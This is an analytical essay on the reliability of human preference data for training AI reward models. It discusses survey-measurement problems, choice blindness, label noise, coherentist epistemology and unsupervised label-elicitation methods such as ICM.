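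The doubts come from research on surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers were often almost unrelated. Many seem to have had no opinion, but answered anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Psychologists later described *constructed preferences*, which people form while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people may choose A over B but rate B higher when asked to rate both. A constructed preference can still reflect things the person cares about, but a different question might have brought different things to mind.

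Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types. Each example shows two or three ratings out of 100 that one person gave to the same reply.

| Type of answer | Example | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A greeting in answer to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
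| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | Agreement with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

To tell these apart, the paper proposes checking whether an annotator's answers stay the same over time, under different wordings, and when the replies appear in a different order. It also proposes checking whether her answers to related questions are consistent with each other.

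### Ratings against rankings

If the second assumption were true, it shouldn't matter much whether annotators rate replies one at a time or compare them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on 500 pairs of replies. Some annotators rated each reply from 1 to 7, while others said which reply in a pair was better or that the two were equal. The formats gave different results for 59.4 per cent of the pairs.

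This figure makes the conflict sound worse than it was. The two formats favoured opposite replies in only 14.2 per cent of pairs. In the other disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. When both produced a winner, it was the same reply about two-thirds of the time. Agreement was still low. The two formats matched for 40.6 per cent of pairs, while two unrelated sets of answers with the same proportions of ties and wins would have matched for about 33 per cent.

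The result also doesn't show that anyone contradicted herself, because 13 people did the ratings and a different 13 did the rankings. Some of the conflict may be ordinary disagreement between people. But the format had another effect that such disagreement doesn't easily explain. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, using feedback from an older OpenAI model, and had each pick the best of 64 replies. When human judges compared the picks with a reference model's replies side by side, the picks based on rankings won 45.1 per cent of the time and those based on ratings 39.2 per cent. When judges rated every reply separately, this advantage disappeared. Which training method people seem to prefer may therefore depend on whether they compare replies or rate them separately.

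### Asking the same person again

Later studies looked for inconsistency within one person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare replies to questions they had once put to ChatGPT themselves, so they should have known what they wanted. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again and favoured the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 per cent). The figure was 74 per cent where they had first called one reply much better, and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. The researchers then trained and tested their model only on the strong preferences.

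Ten people is a small sample, but even a precise figure of 68 per cent wouldn't show how many of the preferences were real. Suppose, for simplicity, that annotators always have to pick a winner. Then the result fits a group in which 36 per cent of choices are settled and the other 64 per cent are random, with half of those matching by chance (36 + 32 = 68). It fits equally well if every annotator picks her preferred reply 80 per cent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In the first group most labels contain no information, while in the second every label is weak evidence of a real preference.

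Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the two groups, because 52 per cent of choices in each would be the same all three times. Asking a fourth time would, but only in a large study, because the predicted share of choices that are the same all four times is 44 per cent in one group and 41 per cent in the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues therefore also look at what people were judging. They used PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated replies from language models. In 44 cases, the same person gave ratings at least 15 points apart to identical replies from the same model to the same prompt. They classify 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. The greeting counts as a non-attitude because the researchers couldn't think of any preference someone might have about it.

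That is a reasonable judgement, but it comes from the researchers' view of what people could care about. The annotator might have given the greeting 100 because nothing was wrong with it, 50 because there was nothing to judge, and 10 because it added nothing to her conversation. In that case she had views about the greeting but couldn't tell from the scale which one to report. The researchers acknowledge that their classifications are interpretations. They also started from inconsistent cases, so their results can't show how common each type is among annotators' answers in general.

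The paper also finds inconsistent ratings in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM, or 20 per cent. This broader count needs similar care because the two replies weren't identical in about half of the 136 pairs, and people can reasonably rate different replies differently.

The evidence on wording comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). Raters were given an example for each end of the scale, a question about the weather in Seattle and a request for help with child trafficking, and were told to place everything else by their own values. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they thought made the same request in different words. In 71 per cent of cases, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17 per cent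 they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a very similar request, and it is hard to see both ratings as considered judgements.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

The paper reports, as its main result, that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 per cent of PluriHarms prompts, and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. If so, the choice of which annotators to keep could decide what a safety system refuses to answer.

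Details in the paper's appendix make both figures less dramatic. The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only half as much, about 6.6 points. The flips come from a simulation that repeatedly draws five annotators and takes a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 of the 150 verdicts flipped when the simulation drew only consistent annotators, and 11 flipped when it drew only inconsistent ones. The headline figure seems to combine the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 per cent. Some verdicts would probably flip even if a developer dropped half the annotators at random, because Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline prompts.

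The paper measures inconsistency by how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, compared with random selections of her ratings, rather than by repeating questions. Suppose Ann rates three prompts about self-harm 90, 95 and 100. Ben rates them 20, 60 and 95, because the first asks how to support a friend and the last asks for a method. Ben could count as less consistent than Ann even though he read the prompts more carefully. This might also help explain why the less consistent annotators gave lower ratings on average, since the ratings of someone who puts nearly every prompt on a harmful theme close to 100 can't vary much.

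So filtering by this measure changes the labels and tends to make them stricter, but the stricter labels may be no closer to what people value. The paper also leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Its replies to objections are stronger. Some critics say that statisticians can already handle unreliable annotators, for instance by estimating each person's error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that this treats non-attitudes and context-dependent preferences as different amounts of the same noise. They say a developer should discard the first and ask a better question about the second. The example of the two imaginary groups who agree with themselves 68 per cent of the time supports this reply.

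Others suspect that the annotators weren't paying attention. The paper reports that inconsistencies remain among people who passed attention checks, and that they depend on the wording and content of the prompts. Testing for inconsistency is also fairly cheap. The paper estimates that repeating 5 per cent of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation job. Another objection is that RLHF works well enough anyway. The paper argues that systematic errors don't average out, but acknowledges that nobody knows how much they affect finished models.

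### Choice blindness

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifty people each compare 20 pairs of replies and sometimes explain their choice on a page that showed only the reply they had picked. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed the rejected reply instead, under a heading that described it as their choice. Participants didn't object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91 per cent). One participant chose an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, but when shown the other reply, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate". Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap *choice blindness*, and first found it with photographs of faces.

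An undetected swap doesn't show that there was no preference. The participants chose before the swap, and they may have had good reasons that they later forgot or didn't check against the page. Someone who picks the 9.15 train over the 9.30 because she has a meeting might not notice that the clerk has printed 9.30 on her ticket, because she trusts the clerk. Wu's participants also had little reason to expect a trick, and they couldn't see the other reply for comparison.

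Their explanations support this. In 69 of the 200 swaps, people gave reasons that fitted the reply they had originally chosen, not the one shown, so they apparently remembered some of their original reasons. In 71 cases the explanation was too vague to match to either reply. The remaining 42 undetected cases are more worrying, because people gave reasons that fitted only the reply they had rejected. A developer therefore can't confirm that a choice expressed a settled preference just by asking the annotator to explain it.

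Wu also cites earlier experiments in which people who accepted a swapped choice later became more likely to favour it. That suggests false feedback can create or change a preference. But a preference that changes after a trick may still have existed before it. Asking the person again without a trick, as the three-day study did, would be a better way to test whether it did.

Wu had recorded the real choices, and ordinary annotation doesn't involve secret swaps, so the 91 per cent figure doesn't mean that most labels are wrong.

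### When labels are wrong

In a separate experiment, Wu tested how much wrong labels would matter by reversing some of Anthropic's comparisons at random and training reward models on the result. Wu measured the *reward margin*, which is how much higher, on average, a model scores the reply people chose than the one they rejected. Reversing about 16 per cent of the labels halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, and it took about 33 per cent to halve it for a model with 2 billion.

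Accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the chosen reply gets the higher score, fell only slightly at first. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10 per cent of the labels, by 2.5 points at 20 per cent and by 4.5 points at 30 per cent.

For example, if 90 of 100 annotators prefer reply A to reply B, and someone reverses a fifth of their labels at random, about 74 labels will be for A. Under the logistic rule with *b* = 1, the estimated gap between the replies' scores falls from ln(90/10), or 2.20, to ln(74/26), or 1.05. The gap has more than halved, but A still scores higher, so accuracy on this pair stays the same.

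A smaller margin is often harmless if only the scale of the rewards changes, but in Wu's experiment the rankings changed too. With 10 per cent of labels reversed, the small model ranked about 11 per cent of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels, though some of that may be normal variation between training runs. Reversing the closest 30 per cent of comparisons did much more damage than reversing a random 30 per cent, and nearly destroyed the signal. The low agreement on "slightly better" judgements after three days suggests that close comparisons are also the ones people are likely to get wrong.

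Developers might not notice such damage. Wu kept the original labels for testing, but a developer's test labels usually come from the same kind of annotators as the training labels and may contain the same errors. The reward model's scores don't reveal it either. When Wu reversed half the labels, so that they contained no information about which reply was better, using the reward model to pick the best of many replies was no better than picking at random, yet the score of its pick kept rising as the number of replies grew.

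### Which questions are equivalent

Keeping only the answers that stay the same across equivalent questions is a good way to remove careless answers and some non-attitudes. A defender of RLHF could argue that developers can identify stable preferences this way, but someone has to decide which questions are equivalent.

For the PluriHarms prompts, one researcher made that decision. The paper treats two prompts about finding security flaws in an app as differing only in wording, though the first asks how a security researcher would find them "without exploiting them" and the second asks for "detailed steps" on behalf of someone studying the subject. In another pair, about self-injury, one prompt says that the user wants to avoid the risks, and the paper treats this as a real difference that should lower the harm rating.

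An annotator who thinks the phrase "without exploiting them" matters too could rate the first security prompt much lower than the second, and under the test this would count as a sign of a constructed preference. Another annotator may suspect that people add reassuring statements to get dangerous information. If she rates the self-injury prompt with the reassurance more than 15 points higher than the one without it, this would count as a sign that she has no real attitude. Both annotators might be applying a clear view of harm that differs from the researcher's.

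The same difficulty affects the question annotators answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "How dangerous is this prompt?" are equivalent, but that adding "and complete" to a question about accuracy changes what it measures. They are clearly right about the second example, but many people would call a cruel insult harmful and not dangerous. To decide whether the two questions about harm are equivalent, a researcher needs a view of what harm is, but the ratings were supposed to be evidence about what harm is.

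A test of consistency over time also requires the occasions to be equivalent. The student with the gentle and blunt replies would fail such a test even if she simply wanted comfort one day and advice the next.

Passing the tests isn't enough either, because an annotator can consistently judge something other than what the question was meant to measure. An annotator who always picks the longer reply will make the same choices next week, under a new wording, with the replies in the opposite order, and on every topic. She passes all four tests, but she is judging only length. Less obviously, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent and express real preferences, but their ratings measure different things. Psychologists say that such a question lacks *measurement invariance*, meaning that it doesn't measure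 the same thing for everyone who answers it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency tests can't detect this problem, and describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a valid answer.

One way to detect whether two groups understand a question differently is to find members of each who answer most other questions alike and see whether they differ on that one. Suppose that nurses and lawyers agree about nearly every reply, except that the nurses rate sympathetic replies as more helpful. The nurses may understand "helpful" differently, in which case the developer should rewrite the question. Or they may understand it in the same way but find sympathy more useful, in which case the developer might give the two groups different replies. The ratings fit both explanations, and the method assumes that both groups understand the other questions in the same way.

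The developer could ask the nurses what they meant by "helpful". That would often settle the matter, since people can usually explain, at least roughly, how they are using a word. But the developer would have learned the meaning from the nurses' explanation, not from their ratings.

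## Whether agreement among signals can replace ground truth

The nurses' explanation would be another signal, and it could also be wrong. But if it fits their ratings, and both fit the replies they choose when they need help themselves, a developer would have more reason to trust the three signals together than any one of them alone. Perhaps no signal has to be ground truth, as long as enough of them agree.

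### Coherentism and two objections to it

The hope that agreement among signals can replace ground truth is close to coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes Otto Neurath's comparison of knowledge to a raft that its crew may have to rebuild on the open sea, where they can replace any plank but only while standing on others.

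Coherentists need an answer to the regress argument, since a chain of reasons that circles back to its start seems to justify nothing. In a 1985 book, BonJour answered that reasons don't have to form a chain. In his view, justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, and a single belief is justified because it belongs to a system that is coherent enough.

Coherence has to mean more than the absence of contradiction, since "Paris is in France" and "hens lay eggs" are consistent but don't support each other. The philosopher C. I. Lewis required each item to be more probable given the rest than it is alone. William Roche quotes an example from James van Cleve in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*. Someone seems to remember a commotion in the night, the smell of a skunk, and the dustbin's lid being on at bedtime, and in the morning the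 bin is on its side. None of this proves that a skunk came, but each item makes the others easier to believe. BonJour added other factors, such as how many anomalies a system leaves unexplained, but said little about how to weigh them against each other.

The *isolation objection* is that a system of beliefs can be coherent, like a good novel, without having anything to do with the world. The *alternative systems objection* is that many incompatible systems can be equally coherent. Both objections apply to value learning. At least two accounts fit everything the student did. One is that she values passing and chose the gentle reply in a weak moment. Another is that she values comfort and rated the blunt reply highly because she wanted to seem tough.

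BonJour's answer relies on *cognitively spontaneous beliefs*, which come to a person without inference, such as the belief that there is a red book on the desk. BonJour required a justified system to include the claim that many such beliefs are reliable. A fantasy would then soon become incoherent, because its believer would keep acquiring beliefs that conflict with it. BonJour argued that a system is probably true if it takes in spontaneous beliefs for a long time and stays coherent and stable.

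That is a plausible account of books and desks. People also react spontaneously to what they value, and the student couldn't choose whether the blunt reply hurt. But to use her reactions in the same way, a developer would have to assume that such reactions are reliable about value. If a community trusted its feelings of disgust, its beliefs could stay coherent for centuries as long as each new case disgusted its members as they expected.

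Donald Davidson held that "nothing can count as a reason for a belief except another belief", but he also argued that most of anyone's beliefs have to be true, because of what it takes to understand a speaker. If a stranger says the same unfamiliar word whenever it starts to rain, an interpreter will take the word to mean "rain" and so count the stranger as usually right. On Davidson's view, a belief in simple cases is about whatever normally causes it, so a whole system of beliefs can't be unconnected to the world.

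Even if Davidson is right, his argument doesn't identify which beliefs are true. It is also harder to apply to evaluations, because the usual cause of a judgement may not be what the judgement is about. If an annotator calls replies "good" mainly when they are long, it doesn't follow that she means "long" by "good". She may be making a mistake she would regret if someone pointed it out.

### Ten suspects

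Using the example of witnesses to a crime, Lewis and BonJour disagreed about whether agreement alone can justify beliefs. Lewis held in 1946 that agreement among fairly unreliable witnesses can make a story very probable, but only if each report has some credibility of its own. BonJour replied that the reports need no initial credibility. He thought that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if each witness is much more likely to be wrong than right.

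Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, sets up a case with ten suspects, one of whom is Smith. Before anyone testifies, each suspect has a probability of 0.1 of being the culprit, so the odds that Smith did it are 1 to 9. Each independent witness who names Smith multiplies those odds by

R = P(the witness names Smith, if Smith is guilty) / P(the witness names Smith, if Smith is innocent)

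A witness has *individual credibility* if R is greater than 1, which means that the witness's report alone raises the probability that it is true. Suppose each witness names the real culprit with some fixed probability, and a mistaken witness is equally likely to name any of the other nine suspects. If that fixed probability is 0.2, R is 0.2 divided by 0.8/9, or 2.25. The table gives the probability that Smith is guilty after every witness has named him.

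| Witnesses who name Smith | Chance that each names the culprit | R | Probability that Smith is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, independent | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.25 | 0.2 |
| 5, independent | 0.2 | 2.25 | 0.865 |
| 5, four of whom copy the first | 0.2 | 2.25, counted once | 0.2 |
| 5, independent | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.003 |

The twenty witnesses in the first row are no more accurate than drawing a name from a hat. Multiplying the odds by 1 twenty times leaves them unchanged, so even unanimous agreement among these witnesses is no evidence that Smith is guilty. Michael Huemer proved a result of this kind for two witnesses in 1997, and Erik Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji later extended it. The result requires *conditional independence*, which means that once we know whether Smith is guilty, learning what one witness said doesn't help us predict what another will say.

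Many people find the result hard to believe, because if twenty strangers who haven't spoken to each other all pick the same man out of ten, they seem to know something. Olsson and Shogenji explain this intuition by pointing out that we tend to imagine witnesses who are as likely to be honest as not. Suppose a witness has a 50 per cent chance of being a truth-teller, who always names the culprit, and is otherwise a liar, who names one of the other nine at random. Then R is 0.5 divided by 0.5/9, which is 9. One such witness raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.9. Each of these witnesses has a great deal of individual credibility, whereas a witness with none would have only a 10 per cent chance of being honest, making lying nine times as likely as honesty.

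### What the result means for coherentists

The third row of the table suggests that Lewis and BonJour may both have been right. The five witnesses in that row are each wrong 80 per cent of the time, yet their agreement makes Smith's guilt quite probable. Roche thinks BonJour meant that a witness lacks credibility when the report leaves the probability at 0.5 or below, whereas Lewis's critics and defenders usually mean that the report does not change the probability. On Roche's reading of BonJour, agreement can produce high probability from reports that lack credibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a very counterintuitive use of "credibility". But the two claims are compatible, whatever BonJour had in mind. The last row shows a limit on both claims, since agreement among witnesses who do worse than chance counts against what they say.

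Huemer (2006), in a review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, sees a dilemma for coherentists. Agreement among beliefs adds no justification unless the beliefs have some individual credibility, but coherentists who grant them this credibility seem to have accepted *weak foundationalism*, the view that some beliefs start with a little justification of their own and coherence increases it.

Roche replies that individual credibility isn't a kind of justification. He adapts BonJour's example of Norman, a clairvoyant who believes that the President is in New York. Norman's power is highly reliable, but he has no evidence that he has it. His belief is excellent evidence of where the President is for anyone who knows about the power, but Norman has no reason to hold it. A coherentist can therefore say that the belief is credible but not justified.

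This reply may well save coherentism as a theory of when people's beliefs are justified. But a developer is like someone deciding whether to believe Norman, so they still need signals that each have some credibility on their own.

Huemer later decided that probability theory doesn't refute coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), he points out that coherentists can reject conditional independence. That condition was meant to exclude witnesses who copy each other, and a weaker one does that. The weaker condition is that once the first witness has named Smith, the second is more likely to name him if Smith is guilty than if he is innocent.

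For example, suppose that two witnesses each name Smith half the time, whether or not he did it. They give the same answer if he is guilty and different answers if he is innocent. One answer alone doesn't change the probability that he is guilty, but if both witnesses name him, he must be guilty. He must also be guilty if neither names him, which is absurd as a model of testimony. Huemer proves that the weaker condition always has a consequence of this sort, as long as each report alone leaves the probability unchanged.

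Huemer avoids it by redefining what it means for a single report to be worthless. Under his definition, the probability that Smith is guilty must stay the same when one witness names him and the other doesn't. But if agreement raises that probability and disagreement doesn't change it, then hearing the first witness must already raise it slightly, because the second might agree. So each witness still has individual credibility in the original sense. Huemer has shown that coherentism is consistent with the mathematics, though he still finds it implausible. Neither version lets a developer start from signals they know nothing about. In the example, someone has to know that the witnesses' answers match only when Smith is guilty.

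### Pooling annotators

Developers who combine several annotators' labels face the same two questions as the police, namely whether each annotator does better than chance and whether they make their mistakes independently. A simple majority vote assumes that the answers to both are roughly yes. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more refined method, which estimates how reliable each annotator is from the labels alone:

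1. Take the majority's answers as provisional true labels.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with the provisional labels to estimate how often she makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each true label, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that Ann is right 90 per cent of the time and that Ben and Cara are each right 60 per cent of the time. Ann calls a reply harmful, and the other two call it harmless. If harmful and harmless replies are equally common, Ann's answer alone gives odds of 9 to 1 that the reply is harmful. Ben's and Cara's answers each divide those odds by 1.5, which leaves 4 to 1, so the method labels the reply harmful despite the majority.

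The method needs an assumption like Lewis's to infer reliability from agreement. Three annotators who are each right 80 per cent of the time will agree in pairs 68 per cent of the time, and so will three who are each wrong 80 per cent of the time. Swapping "harmful" and "harmless" in all the estimated true labels, and reversing the estimates of everyone's accuracy to match, gives a solution that fits the data exactly as well. Starting from the majority vote leads the method to the solution in which most people are mostly right. That is nearly always the sensible choice, but the labels themselves don't favour it.

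The standard method also assumes conditional independence, which is harder to defend. Suppose that five annotators compare 100 pairs of replies. Four always pick the longer reply, while the fifth always picks the better one. The longer reply is better in 60 pairs. The majority picks the longer reply every time, so the method scores the four as perfect and the fifth as only 60 per cent accurate. Adding more annotators who favour length would increase its confidence in these scores. The annotators needn't have copied each other, since a shared shortcut has the same effect.

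Developers can reduce this problem by modelling known shared habits, for instance by comparing replies of equal length. But they first have to suspect a habit and decide that it is a bias. If four annotators all prefer polite replies, that preference might be a bias or a value. The method also assumes that each item has one true label, so if the nurses and the lawyers want different things from a reply, it will treat the smaller group as bad at labelling.

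Different kinds of signal, such as a person's choices, ratings and reports of feeling, can share an error, though combining them seems safer than combining people who do the same task. In the cold-water experiment, students' choices and their later ratings of overall discomfort both favoured the longer trial, which had more pain, because both depended on the same misleading memory. Only the reports that students gave with the dial during the trials disagreed, so a majority vote among the three signals would have recommended the longer trial.

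### Labels that predict one another

A language model can take the place of the annotators. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels a set of examples without using any human labels. It uses a *pretrained* model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training to follow instructions or please users. The method looks for the set of labels with the highest score, where

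score = α × P − I

P is *mutual predictability*, the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label when that label is hidden and the model is given all the other labelled examples. I is the number of logical contradictions among the labels, and α is a weight, which Wen and colleagues first set to 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. One is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another is the reverse. The other two compare hacking a program's tests with writing correct code, again in both directions. The probabilities in the following table are invented.

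| Claims labelled true | Probability of each hidden label | 50 × P | I | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Honesty and hacking the tests are more harmless | 0.5 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| All four | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first set of labels beats the second because its labels reflect one idea of harmlessness, which makes each of them easy to guess from the others. But labelling everything true makes guessing easier still. With these numbers it gets the best score, even though it contains two contradictory pairs, each of which the formula counts twice. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score did leave many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly:

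1. Choose a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model makes most probable given all the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two examples involved and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the new set of labels if its score is higher. If it is lower, keep it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.
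5. Return to the second step.

Occasionally accepting a worse score helps the search escape from a set of labels that no single change would improve.

The results were so good that Wen and colleagues at first suspected a mistake, and one of them repeated the work with different code. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can recognise common misconceptions, models trained on ICM's labels were 90.9 per cent accurate, against 92.0 per cent for models trained on the benchmark's correct labels. For checking solutions to school maths problems, the figures were 77.0 and 78.1 per cent. On Alpaca, where the task is to say which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, accuracy was 68.0 per cent with ICM's labels and 65.5 per cent with ordinary human labels.

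Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model with a version of ICM, then used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Another of Anthropic's reward models produced the scores, so they measure how well the assistant's replies met that model's criteria.

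### What people still supplied

No person labelled the training examples, but people wrote the task description and the consistency rules. Without a description such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", nothing would favour sorting replies by helpfulness over length or politeness. One rule is that A can't be better than B while B is better than A, and another is that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right. Without the first rule, the search on Alpaca nearly always collapsed, typically by giving every example the same label.

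These rules are sometimes less safe to assume for values than for arithmetic, though they are hard to object to. Two different ways of comforting a friend can both be right, unlike two different answers to "What is 7 times 8?" The rule for Alpaca also requires the task description to mean the same thing in both orders. And ranking replies as better or worse leaves no way to say that neither is better, as some annotators would want to say about the student's two replies.

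People also set the standard for success. The correct labels for the Alpaca test came from a majority vote among four people, while each training label came from one person. A majority vote partly removes individual annotators' quirks, so a method that predicted the typical opinion perfectly could beat one trained on individual labels. ICM's 68.0 per cent is therefore good evidence that it can recover what most people would say about helpfulness, but not that most people are right.

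Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM can draw out a concept only if the concept is *salient* to the model, meaning roughly that the model readily uses it to sort the examples, and people don't usually judge how good a poem is by whether it mentions the sun.

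The sun-lover's taste is odd but coherent. A few labelled poems would probably reveal it, but no amount of agreement among unlabelled poems could. Value learning often aims to learn what a particular person values, and people differ in ways that matter more than their taste in poetry. Someone might want blunt criticism of her essays but not of her cooking, and a model with no data from her would have no basis for predicting this.

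### Where the agreement gets its credibility

ICM could look like a counterexample to Lewis, because coherence seems to have produced accurate labels from almost no initial information. When Wen and colleagues asked the pretrained models for answers directly, accuracy was about 60 per cent on TruthfulQA and near chance (50 per cent) on the other two tasks. ICM's search started with random labels and still ended with good ones. With one model on TruthfulQA, it did only moderately worse when all the starting labels were wrong.

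But the evidence comes from the model's judgements about which labels go together, not from the random labels themselves. The model learned to make those judgements from a vast amount of human writing, in which people mostly get arithmetic right and mostly approve of honesty. If the model answers a direct question poorly, that shows only that asking was a bad way to get at this knowledge.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) develop this explanation mathematically. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the whole set. ICM's mutual predictability is closely related to this quantity. They argue that the process needs no new labels because the pretrained model already contains the supervision.

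In one of their examples, 30 per cent of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The other 70 per cent are split equally among four combinations, with mustard or something else on the burger and ketchup or something else on the chips, so each combination has 17.5 per cent. The most coherent answer is mayonnaise on both, although mayonnaise is not the most popular sauce for either food.

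The example also shows why coherence and accuracy can differ. If the task is to guess what a randomly chosen person has on each food, "mayonnaise" is right 30 per cent of the time for both burgers and chips. "Mustard" is right 35 per cent of the time for burgers, and so is "ketchup" for chips. Guessing mustard and ketchup would therefore be right more often, but someone who wanted a complete set of tastes that real people have would choose mayonnaise twice.

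Qiu and colleagues also prove a theorem about methods that prefer answers a model can describe briefly. Among these methods, the guaranteed minimum accuracy in bad cases is highest when the model is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They take pretrained models to be the best available approximation of that process. They note that the theorem concerns only this lower bound and doesn't prove that these methods work best in practice. Their explanation of why maximising coherence alone should do as well as maximising coherence and fitting known labels together remains a conjecture.

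It is reasonable to think that a model of human writing comes close to the process that generates correct answers in arithmetic, but whether this holds for values is in dispute. A pretrained model approximates what people write, and people may write things about value that are mistaken or that they don't live by. The theorem doesn't establish how close such a model comes to the process that generates correct answers about values.

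Qiu and colleagues discuss the worry that their method could find a coherent set of falsehoods, such as a conspiracy theory. They answer that a pretrained model assigns a low probability to most such sets, because they conflict with so much else in its training data. They add that people have almost always exposed false ideologies by finding incoherence in them. Their example is slavery, which conflicted with the idea of universal human rights.

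The first part of this answer is convincing about conspiracy theories on well-documented subjects, but the example of slavery is less convincing. Defenders of slavery could restore coherence by giving up slavery or by denying that rights are universal, and many did the second, so coherence didn't determine which belief they should change. To explain why giving up slavery was the improvement, we need to say that its wrongness was more credible than the defenders' other beliefs, which is a claim about the credibility of individual beliefs.

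### Moral labels and salient mistakes

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgements, using four open models and about 2,000 examples from Norm Bank, a large collection of everyday judgements such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels were at least 81 per cent accurate for every model, about as good as training on human labels. On a second benchmark, ETHICS, ICM did best on common-sense morality, where one model's accuracy rose from 67 to 96 per cent. It did worst on questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant, where two of the models reached only about 60 per cent.

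"Accurate" here means in agreement with people researchers recruited online. The Norm Bank paper describes the dataset as a record of participants' views, not a standard of how to behave. ETHICS excludes ambiguous items, in some cases keeping only those on which at least four of five people agreed. ICM therefore did well on questions where people already agree, which are also the ones where a developer least needs help.

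Another of their tests measured social bias by asking whether models affirm human rights for 213 groups of people. Pretrained models failed in 12.0 per cent of cases and ICM in 4.1 per cent. But some of the statements say that a group *has* a right, such as the right to defend themselves if accused of a crime. That is not the law in some countries, so a model could fail by correctly answering a factual question. All the models did better when the statements said that people *should have* the right, which suggests that some of the failures came from ambiguity rather than prejudice.

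In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the most salient pattern in the data isn't the one the developer wants. They used a method related to ICM that takes less compute, rather than ICM itself. In this method, a model labels examples, then labels them again using its own labels as a guide. They also tested several methods that look for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones.

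In one experiment, the examples were political statements that could be true or false and could lean left or right. The methods labelled political leaning when the instructions were about leaning, but nearly all of them still produced labels that matched leaning better than truth when the instructions were about truth. In another experiment, Canavan and colleagues added a remark to each maths problem stating that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in a solution reduced accuracy much less, presumably because punctuation is less salient.

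These failures are of the same kind as the annotators' preference for longer replies. The labels fit together well because they all reflect one pattern, but it is the wrong one. The task description was supposed to prevent this, but it wasn't enough in these cases. The experiments used fairly small models from 2024, and stronger models may follow the description better. The repeated labelling method, which is the closest to ICM, also did better than the others in a similar test with comments from a news site, so the results don't show how often ICM would fail in this way.

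Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political claims about how things ought to be, which they assumed had no definite answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. They measured how much of the spread in each method's scores came from the maths, where half would mean equal confidence about both. No method reached 60 per cent. It would be surprising if these methods had found out which political claims are true, even if, as some philosophers would say, a claim about justice can be as true as a sum. Someone looking only at the methods' confidence would see no sign of a problem.

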